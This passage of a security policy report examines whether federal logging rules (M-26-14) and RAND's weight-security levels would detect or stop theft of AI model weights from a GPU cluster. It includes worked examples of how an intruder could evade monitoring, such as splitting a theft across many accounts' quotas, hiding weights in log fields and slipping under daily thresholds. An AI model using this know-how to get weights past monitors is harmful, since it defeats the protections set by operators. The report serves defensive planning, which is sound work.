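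The results go to the dashboards of Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation (CDM), CISA's program for tracking agencies' devices and their weaknesses. Vought suggests that agencies use CDM data to check whether their logs cover all their technology, which is a good argument for the count of 3,200. However, CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Improving Asset Visibility and Vulnerability Detection* says that the directive does not address hardware or software management, and M-26-14 uses the hardware and software inventories.

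Annual FISMA reporting follows a different rule. CISA's *FY25 FISMA CIO Metrics* (2025) define an agency's hardware total as the sum of its government-furnished endpoints, networking devices and input/output devices. A data processing unit might be a networking device or part of its server, and a management controller fits none of the categories well. CISA's *FY24 FISMA CIO Metrics* (2023) put "unknown" devices discovered by CDM on a separate line outside that total, so a controller that CDM tools did not recognize might not count toward it.

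Counting every device separately is safer, because an intruder could take over a controller or data processing unit without first breaking into the server's operating system. The agency should state whichever rule it picks beside its score, because changing the rule could by itself raise the score from Level 0 to Level 2.

### Equal weight for every asset

All of these rules give each asset the same weight. The next table assumes the agency has usable logs from everything except the devices in the first column.

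| Devices without usable logs | Coverage of 3,200 assets | Coverage of 1,200 assets |
|---|---|---|
| 40 storage servers | 98.75%, Level 4 | 96.7%, Level 4 |
| Storage servers and all 10 login and management nodes | 98.4%, Level 4 | 95.8%, Level 4 |
| All of those and the 150 switches | 93.75%, Level 3 | 83.3%, Level 2 |

The cluster stays at Level 4 under both asset counts even if all the logs from its storage servers, which hold the checkpoints, are missing. If the agency counts 3,200 assets and the missing logs are instead those of 161 data processing units, coverage falls just below 95% and the cluster drops to Level 3.

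The gap can also disappear from the coverage score. If the agency never listed the storage servers, its inventory would still contain 98.75% or 96.7% of the assets, which is Level 4. Coverage of the listed assets would then be 100%. This could happen by accident, for example if a vendor maintains the storage as a sealed appliance and doesn't allow inventory software on it.

Under the rescinded 2021 memorandum, an agency's rating did depend on how important the missing records were, and OMB also told agencies to start with high-impact systems and high-value assets. If the memorandum's Linux file-access entry covered parallel file systems, these 40 servers alone could have kept the whole agency at EL0, which would have been a disproportionate penalty.

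The same problem recurs when the agency reports its results. If the agency has 200 systems, the cluster and a website that lists office opening hours each count as 0.5% of the total.

### Whether the other elements reveal the gap

Of the model's measures, only collection operations could reveal missing storage logs. It is the share of the "minimum baseline logging requirements" for which logs produce actionable alerts. Inventory visibility does not reveal missing storage logs, because a server can be in the inventory without sending any logs. Data retention and log management concern how the agency keeps the logs it has.

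M-26-14 does not specify how to calculate this share. Its appendix of minimum requirements has five numbered items, including the retention period and accurate time stamps, and all eleven activities are under the fifth. The eleven activities are the more natural basis for the calculation, because an alert can hardly cover a retention period. The memorandum also does not specify whether the activities have equal weight.

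If they do, the cluster without storage logs fails the two activities that depend most on storage records, items accessed and data affected. The selective audit rules suggested earlier for the GPU servers would not record file opens either. Alerts then cover nine of the eleven activities, or 82%. A stricter assessor would also fail the eleventh activity, automated alerts for all the others, leaving eight, or 73%. Level 3 requires at least 70%, so the cluster passes either way.

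The gap would show up at Level 4, which requires 95%. Because there are only eleven activities and they carry equal weight, an agency can reach 95% only by covering all of them. But M-26-14 sets no deadline for Level 4.

Collection operations is more useful when records from the login and management nodes are also missing. Without them, the agency probably also could not determine who performed an operation or how an attacker moved between systems. Under the strict reading, six activities remain, or 55%, which lowers the cluster to Level 2.

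### The overall level

The next table shows plausible scores for the cluster if all 3,200 devices are counted separately and the logging plan requires logs from every one.

| Element | Assumed state of the cluster | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory visibility | 3,000 of 3,200 assets (93.75%), updated daily; 200 data processing units missing | 3 |
| Collection coverage | 2,500 of the 3,000 listed assets (83.3%); nothing from 460 controllers and the 40 storage servers | 2 |
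| Collection operations | Alerts for 8 of 11 activities (73%), routinely tuned | 3 |
| Data retention | Searchable for 3 months, retrievable for 12 | 3 |
| Log management | Encrypted in storage and in transit, but not hashed | 2 |

The cluster is at Level 2 overall because its weakest elements are at Level 2. If the agency relied on the weekly scans in CISA's 2022 directive instead of daily updates, the cluster would be at Level 1 on inventory, and therefore overall, even if the scans found every device.

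To reach Level 3 by July 2027, the agency has to start hashing its logs and raise coverage to 90% of the listed assets. Adding 200 of the missing controllers would bring coverage to exactly 90%, while adding the 40 storage servers would bring it to only 84.7%, still Level 2. Controller logs are worth having, and an agency that wants to raise its score quickly has no reason to start with storage.

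After those changes, the cluster would be at Level 3 but would breach the memorandum's minimum requirements on data access and searchable retention. If the agency counted 1,200 assets and its plan did not require controller logs, its inventory would already be complete, its coverage would be 96.7%, and it would only need to add hashing.

### How far the logging plan and the LRA can help

The logging plan can partly address this criticism by requiring file-access logs from the storage servers. This is worth doing because OMB and CISA both receive the plan, so a missing log becomes a failure to carry out a written commitment. It does not change the score much, since the 40 servers are only 1.25% of the assets.

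The score could fall much further if the plan required, for every GPU server, a record of each checkpoint file that the server opens, whichever machine produces the record. If everything but the storage servers sent logs and nothing recorded those opens, the 1,000 GPU servers would fail along with the storage servers. Coverage would fall to 67.5% of 3,200 assets (Level 1) or 13.3% of 1,200 (Level 0). Turning on file auditing at the storage servers would then make all 1,040 servers pass. But an agency that wrote this requirement into its plan would be choosing a lower score, and M-26-14 provides no incentive to do so.

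The LRA must emphasize high-value assets, as Vought directs. According to Barmettler, each logging plan must explain how the agency sets priorities, including for high-value assets, and where it will log more than the minimum. This could put the cluster ahead of the agency's other systems for money and staff, but it doesn't change how the agency calculates the percentages.

The LRA's own tests address this better. For incident response, Barmettler reports, the LRA tests whether responders can identify the affected systems, accounts and data, and reconstruct what users and processes did. The agency in this example would fail that test because it could not tell which checkpoints an intruder had read. Help Net Security also describes an LRA checklist for testing whether logs are usable, timely and detailed enough in practice. However, agencies assess themselves, and nothing in the maturity table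 lowers an agency's level for a poor result.

An agency could also define the storage as a separate system. Without logs from its servers, that system would have little or no coverage and score Level 0, so the gap would appear in the agency's reported results. This is probably the most effective remedy within the current scale, but the agency would need a second set of security documents and would report one more failing system.

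### Measures to report beside the score

An operator can report coverage for each zone as well as for the whole cluster. This table uses the same assumptions as the overall score, but counts the 200 devices missing from the inventory as unlogged.

| Zone | Devices | With usable logs | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access and management | 160 | 160 | 100% |
| Computing | 3,000 | 2,340 | 78% |
| Data storage | 40 | 0 | 0% |
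| Whole cluster | 3,200 | 2,500 | 78% |

The zero in the storage row stands out. Zone figures are still limited, because a storage server may send many logs about its disks but none about who opened which file.

The share of checkpoint reads that the logs record is a more direct measure. The operator can estimate it from routine job restarts, because a restarting training job has to open every file in its last checkpoint, 1,000 in the example. If the scheduler shows a restart and the storage logs contain only 600 of those opens, the logs missed 40% of the reads.

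Restarts all follow the same path, so the operator should also test the paths a thief might use. A script could make 100 reads of dummy checkpoint files at random times, from login nodes and GPU servers and under several accounts. Staff would count how many appear in the security operations center's searchable logs with the correct file and user. If all 100 appear, the operator can be about 95% confident that the logs capture at least 97% of reads like those in the test. Some reads should use a service account that already has the file open, because Lustre may not record a second open.

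The same test can measure how long records take to reach the security operations center. The agency could put the results in its logging plan, beside its expected arrival times and its methods for validating its logging. The slowest record matters more than the average. If it takes 40 minutes to arrive, the 27-minute checkpoint download in the S3 example would already be over.

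## Monitoring at the higher weight-security levels

An agency's score under M-26-14 measures how completely it collects and keeps its logs, regardless of who might attack it. For each level from SL1 to SL5, RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) specifies a type of attacker and lists measures that should stop that attacker from stealing a model's weights. RAND offers the lists as benchmarks for security teams to adapt, and says that they are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

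### Levels defined by the attacker

RAND's researchers sorted hacking operations into five categories by skill and resources, and defined one security level for each. They also listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribing staff. With help from experts they interviewed, they estimated the chance that a single operation in each category would succeed with each method against an average technology company. They generally introduced a protective measure at the lowest level whose attackers had more than a 20% chance of success with the method it blocks.

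| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Monitoring that RAND adds | Limit on data leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | A log of which account accessed the weights, and when | None |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Records of all sensitive interactions, which nobody can edit; control of stray copies | None |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies and insiders | Human review of samples, automated anomaly detection, decoy weights | Under 1% of the weights' size a year, for one type of research access |
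| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Logs protected by hardware, alerts on any unfamiliar behavior, practice thefts | About 5% of the weights' size a year, enforced by hardware on all connections |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nothing new for digital monitoring; more physical supervision and inspection | 50 gigabytes a month from an isolated network |

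Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The percentages are RAND's examples, and RAND calls for more research before anyone sets the SL4 figure.

A federal impact rating depends on the harm a breach would do, so it can differ from a cluster's RAND security level. NIST's baselines do not address insiders or advanced persistent threats, whereas RAND defines SL3 partly by resistance to insiders and SL4 by resistance to state hackers. A cluster could therefore meet every control in the high baseline and still fall short of SL3.

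The measures needed to meet each of RAND's security levels can also change. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources increasingly capable. If criminal groups gain methods that only states had in 2024, a company that follows the 2024 list for SL3 will no longer stop the attackers SL3 is meant to stop.

### From an access log to restricted interfaces

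At SL1, the operator only needs to record which account accessed the weights, or the storage that holds them, and when. This omits the source and outcome of the access, which are among the six elements that AU-3 requires.

At SL2, the operator must record every sensitive interaction, which RAND defines as direct access to the weights, to code that can access them, or to code and settings that affect the system's security. The operator therefore cannot omit successful reads of weight files, as it could under AU-2. The records go into a system that lets software add entries but not change them.

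The operator must also either prevent stray copies of the weights or search the network for them regularly. This would cover the copies in personal folders that directory-based logging misses. But RAND leaves insiders out of the threat model at SL2 and calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

At SL3, even authorized users lose direct read access to every copy of the weights and must work through interfaces that make copying difficult. RAND suggests services that the security team has checked, a server that limits its total output, or a computer cut off from all networks in a room that nobody may enter or leave with a storage device. RAND concedes that many existing workflows, including popular debugging and interpretability software, would not meet this requirement because they need full access to the weights.

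Detection is much easier when only a few approved services may read the weights, because any other account that opens a weight file is a reason for an immediate alert. On an ordinary cluster, engineers who evaluate models open weight files every day, so a thief using an engineer's account looks normal in the logs. The alert depends on storage logs of file opens, which the operator has to turn on.

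At SL3, RAND adds automated detection of unusual behavior, such as jumps in traffic, long connections or large outputs that are not human-readable text. The software must add up each user's activity over many small sessions, and all users' activity at any one time, so that a thief cannot hide by splitting up the theft. Staff also review samples of the traffic. RAND suggests decoys too, such as a fake copy of the weights on a poorly secured server that no employee uses. Any access to it would trigger an alert, though many experts told RAND that decoys are ineffective.

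One of RAND's examples shows why monitoring needs to add up activity over long periods. Under the limited-output option, each approved researcher might receive one gigabyte of output a month, with at most 50 accounts, for a total of 600 gigabytes a year. RAND notes that models still work reasonably well when their weights are rounded to 4 bits, which would shrink a 2-terabyte model stored at 16 bits per weight to 500 gigabytes. An intruder who controlled all 50 accounts could remove that copy in ten months without exceeding any account's quota.

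RAND's guideline for the same option is a total below 1% of the weights' size per year, which is 20 gigabytes for this model. The quotas would meet that guideline only for a model larger than 60 terabytes. An operator using them for a smaller model would have to lower them or monitor the combined total.

### Hardware-enforced monitoring at SL4

At SL4, RAND assumes attackers know of many undisclosed software flaws, so it no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. The weights stay in a protected setup, which may be one device or a whole data center, with few, closely managed outside connections.

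Hardware must also prevent anyone from editing the monitoring logs. RAND's example is a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. The diode sends the records to a separate network with no other connections. An intruder who controlled every server in the cluster could stop sending records or send false ones, but could not reach records already sent. This goes further than the federal baselines, none of which includes AU-9(1), the enhancement for hardware-enforced write-once logs.

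At SL4, RAND's approach to anomaly detection requires every communication to match one of a small number of well-understood uses, and anything else raises an alert until staff have explained it. Ordinary anomaly detection software instead looks for signs of attack within a large amount of permitted behavior. RAND's approach is practical only where few kinds of communication remain. On the example cluster, where engineers can start whatever jobs they like, the alerts would probably overwhelm the SOC. RAND accepts that an organization may be unable to cover all of its systems this way and will have to choose which ones to cover.

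The time-buffered review at SL4 applies to changes in the code that controls access to the weights. At least 24 hours must pass between a proposed change and its adoption, so that several people can see and block it. This prevents an attacker who has taken over several employees' devices from proposing and approving a malicious change overnight. The delay does not apply to data leaving the system.

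RAND also recommends that operators test their defenses as a whole by trying to steal the weights. Software inside the protected setup repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact an internet address, while a team searches by hand for routes the software would miss. A successful practice theft would reveal a weakness that a federal assessment, which checks controls one at a time, could miss.

RAND's SL4 list includes compliance with FedRAMP High, for which it asks for equivalent controls but not certification. Since 2024, FedRAMP has dropped most of that tier's fixed values, including the one for log retention, so the requirement is now vaguer. RAND sets no retention period of its own at any level. An operator could therefore claim to meet SL4 and delete its logs after 30 days, even though RAND notes that most advanced persistent threats go undiscovered for years.

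The limit on output also creates a logging problem that RAND does not discuss. For a 2-terabyte model, 5% a year is 100 gigabytes, an average of about 25 kilobits a second across all connections. Under the selective audit rules suggested earlier, the example cluster's GPU nodes alone would write 432 gigabytes of logs a day, or about 158 terabytes a year. Sending those logs to an outside SOC would take nearly 1,600 times the allowance.

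The log network would therefore have to be inside the protected boundary and as secure as the weights. Otherwise an intruder could hide pieces of the model in filenames or other free-text fields, and the logging system would carry them out. A federal agency could still comply with M-26-14 by keeping the logs inside the boundary and giving its analysts workstations there. Handing a large set of logs to CISA or the FBI after an incident would be harder and would probably mean sending encrypted drives under guard.

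RAND also recommends confidential computing at SL4, which keeps weights encrypted except inside a protected area of the processor. The decryption key stays in that area, so a thief who copied a checkpoint from storage could not use it. Monitoring would then depend less on records of file reads and more on records of which processors received a key and what code they were running. In mid-2024, RAND described confidential computing for GPUs as not yet ready for production. GPU versions at that time also lacked the protection against physical attacks that RAND requires.

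### SL5 and the rules for classified systems

The SL5 list has no section on monitoring. The operator keeps everything from SL4 and adds isolation. The weights must be either on a network with no outside connections or in tamper-proof hardware that cannot output them. Several people must approve anything that leaves the isolated network, and the total may not exceed 50 gigabytes a month. Nobody may work on the system alone, and staff inspect the devices about once a week for hidden hardware.

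At SL5, RAND also requires protection equivalent to that for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI), which covers intelligence sources and methods, but it does not require government accreditation. The only specification it names for this is the technical manual for building the secure rooms where staff handle such material. For everything else, it tells organizations to consult the relevant government bodies, so the audit rules that TS/SCI equivalence implies have to be inferred.

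The public rules for national security systems give some indication of what monitoring at these levels might involve. *Insider Threat Overlays* (2018), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), lists two instructions from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS) among its authorities. CNSSI 1253, in its 2014 edition, covers how agencies categorize these systems and select their controls, including audit controls. CNSSI 1015, from September 2013, covers managing audit records across an organization. Intelligence agencies have a further standard, ICS 500-27, on collecting and sharing audit data. These rules apply to the national security systems that M-26-14 exempts, and a private laboratory would adopt them voluntarily.

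The same list includes a CNSS directive on protecting national security systems from insiders. Agencies that handle classified information must run insider threat programs, and NIST notes that these must monitor individual employees' activity on government-owned classified computers. This monitoring records what a person does during a session, which AU-14 covers but federal baselines for ordinary systems don't require. RAND introduces an insider threat program of this standard at SL4, so a laboratory aiming for that level would need to monitor its staff much more closely than M-26-14 requires of a civilian agency.

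### What the SL5 Standard covers

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort, is trying to turn RAND's top weight-security level into detailed requirements. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, its participants include decision-makers from AI laboratories, national security leaders, data center operators and chip providers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) is a preliminary version 0.1.

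The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, like NIST's guidance for supercomputers, but it deliberately covers only measures that an organization must plan years in advance, such as constructing secure buildings, buying suitable chips and vetting staff. The task force wants laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to activate it within six months of deciding to do so.

Thiergart and colleagues' draft tailors controls from ten families, but none from the audit and accountability family. It does draw on the system and information integrity family, which includes SI-4 on system monitoring. FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity (SI)* lists 102 controls and enhancements in that family, and the draft tailors five, covering malicious code, the startup process, firmware and signed software. SI-4 appears only in a cross-reference, in guidance that organizations should add detection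 and response to their other defenses against exfiltration.

The draft still contains scattered record-keeping requirements. Staff must log everything that escorted visitors do in the secure areas. Operators must continuously verify that accelerators (the chips that run AI models) are executing only approved code, and keep tamper-evident logs of these checks. The insider threat program must monitor people more intensively the closer their work brings them to the weights. None of these requirements specifies how long to keep the records. The monitoring may also conflict with state law, and Thiergart and colleagues list its feasibility in California and Illinois as an open question.

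Thiergart and colleagues state that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, so the missing audit controls are still planned. Later versions will map the requirements to Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's level for cloud services that hold information classified up to Secret, and to the frameworks that level draws on, FedRAMP High and CNSSI 1253. Operators will have to wait for those versions to learn the exact logging requirements for SL5. Even then, a Secret-level baseline may not match the TS/SCI protection that RAND recommends.

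Most logging can reasonably wait, because an operator can install audit software in months but cannot quickly rebuild a data center. The exception is recording when a program reads weights from GPU memory, which the usual logs do not show and only the chip itself is well placed to record. According to the draft, chip makers must design security features into the silicon before manufacturing begins. Its list of features to demand in contracts includes memory isolation, encrypted links and proof of identity, but no audit record of access to the weights. If operators will want such a record in 2029, the requirement belongs in a draft about long lead times.

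Thiergart and colleagues rely mainly on preventing the weights from leaving. The main SL5 network has no external connections and contains Weight Enclaves, separate zones for the systems that handle the weights directly. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may program interactively there. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, so that stealing the weights would take too long to be useful even if nobody noticed. The draft does not yet give a figure for this limit.

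### Explaining a theft or stopping it

A 10-gigabit connection carries 1.25 gigabytes a second, so a thief could copy out a 2-terabyte model in about 27 minutes. The year of logs that M-26-14 requires could let investigators work out which account the thief used, which files that account opened and where the thief sent them. But by then the thief has the model, and no investigation can retrieve it. An agency that loses personal data can warn the people affected, but the owner of stolen weights can do much less, since a thief can remove the model's safety training and use it without restrictions.

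The table compares the speed of a theft with the speed that RAND's limits would allow.

| Route out | Full 2-terabyte model | 500-gigabyte version with 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10-gigabit connection with no limit | 27 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100-megabit limit on outgoing traffic | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| SL4 example, 5% of the full size a year | 20 years | 5 years |
| SL5 limit, 50 gigabytes a month | 40 months | 10 months |

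RAND wrote the SL5 limit as a fixed amount and the SL4 example as a percentage of the model's size. The two are equal for a 12-terabyte model, and the SL4 percentage is stricter for smaller ones. An SL5 operator has to meet both, and people must also review what leaves the isolated network.

Even the SL4 allowance may be too high. RAND warns that stealing a quarter of some models might be enough to gain dangerous capabilities, and at that rate a quarter of the 4-bit version could be stolen in 15 months. It therefore advises operators to assume that the useful part of a model is at most a tenth the size of the stored file. For the example model, this would reduce the annual allowance to 10 gigabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection could transfer in eight seconds.

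The federal rules cover detection as well as records, but M-26-14's maturity table sets no time limit for alerts or responses. If an alert arrives five minutes after a 10-gigabit-per-second transfer starts, and an analyst needs another 15 minutes to confirm it and cut the connection, 1.5 terabytes will have been transferred.

The physical rules for classified rooms set deadlines for responding to alarms, and the public logging rules for AI clusters have no equivalent. Thiergart and colleagues summarize the physical rules as requiring guards to respond within five minutes if secret material is stored in the open, and within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers.

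An operator can respond faster by letting software block suspicious transfers automatically, but false alarms can disrupt legitimate work. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, monitoring methods that work in ordinary offices may be infeasible at the data rates of AI systems, and lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an incident. Lost computing time is the strongest objection to measures that halt a training job. Pausing one outgoing transfer until two people approve it wastes little computing time, because the GPUs can keep working.

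A speed limit would also help clusters well below SL4. If the example cluster's data transfer nodes could send no more than 100 megabits a second in total, a thief would need almost two days to remove the full model. The SOC would have time to act on an alert, even one based on records that arrive hours late. Staff who legitimately move models would have to wait as long or get approval for a faster transfer.

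Long retention also has some value for detection. A thief could steal the model in a year by sending 5.5 gigabytes a day, an amount few daily thresholds would catch on a busy cluster. With six months of searchable records, a program that totaled the traffic to each outside address would find about a terabyte going to one place. Detection would still be late, but half the model would not yet have been stolen. The federal requirement for searchable logs makes this search possible, though M-26-14 does not specifically require the search.

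Limits on output work only because weights are large. They do not protect algorithmic insights, the techniques that make a model better or cheaper to train, which may fit in a few lines of code or an engineer's memory. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) propose a separate five-level scale for these insights and rename the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 to distinguish the two scales. They regard careless conversations, conference talks and similar human leaks as major risks that technical controls alone cannot address. File access logs would rarely show such a leak.

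### Where the experts disagree

RAND based its benchmarks largely on interviews with 32 people, including government security specialists, industry experts and senior staff at frontier AI companies. They largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed on the basic question of what would be enough for SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

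The experts RAND consulted disagreed most sharply about measures that slow people down. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others considered that unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. There was also what RAND calls a "heated debate" over rate limits on output, which supporters thought prevent theft with little effect on legitimate work and opponents thought are ineffective and severely harm that work.

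The example model suggests why both sides could be right. An allowance of 100 gigabytes a year is generous for a research group that needs only charts and test scores. But a public chatbot sends text to its customers, and at about four bytes per token (a word or part of one), the same allowance covers only about 800 tokens a second, enough for a small number of simultaneous users. RAND lets an organization run several protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights, which would allow more output. But if the 5% limit applies to each setup separately, a thief with access to 20 of them could steal the whole model within a year by taking a different twentieth from each.

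Thiergart and colleagues mostly avoid this conflict by designing their network for development, training and internal use. Their main case is a laboratory whose models do AI research, so its most valuable output stays inside the company. They suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning, or summarizing results, before anything leaves the enclave. It is still unclear whether a laboratory can serve the public at SL5, and RAND thinks that doing so would require specialized hardware that did not exist in 2024.

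Little public evidence exists to settle these disputes. RAND based its estimates of what state hackers can do on expert judgment, and many of its national security interviewees said that most of the top-level state attacks they know of never became public. The SL4 and SL5 lists are better read as informed proposals than tested thresholds. RAND's case for basic security measures is stronger, because experts overwhelmingly agreed on the importance of modern infrastructure that lets a security team control and monitor its systems.

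### Which levels laboratories have reached

There is little public information on which security levels laboratories have reached. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, the task force's co-leader, Thiergart (2025), gave a personal estimate that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, that the most advanced might have begun some SL4 work, and that some laboratories were at a much lower level. Thiergart noted that the laboratories do not state their levels publicly.

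Under RAND's benchmarks, a laboratory that had just reached SL2 would have tamper-resistant records of who accessed the weights, but might lack automated anomaly detection and limits on copying by staff. An insider could probably still take a model, though the logs would help identify the person afterward.

The estimate is more than 18 months old, and laboratories may have improved since. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible and would probably need help from the national security community. The task force set a target of 2028 or 2029, which implies it did not expect any laboratory to reach SL5 soon. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues likewise conclude that the top two levels for algorithmic insights might need government support, but think most frontier developers may already be taking the measures at the lower levels.
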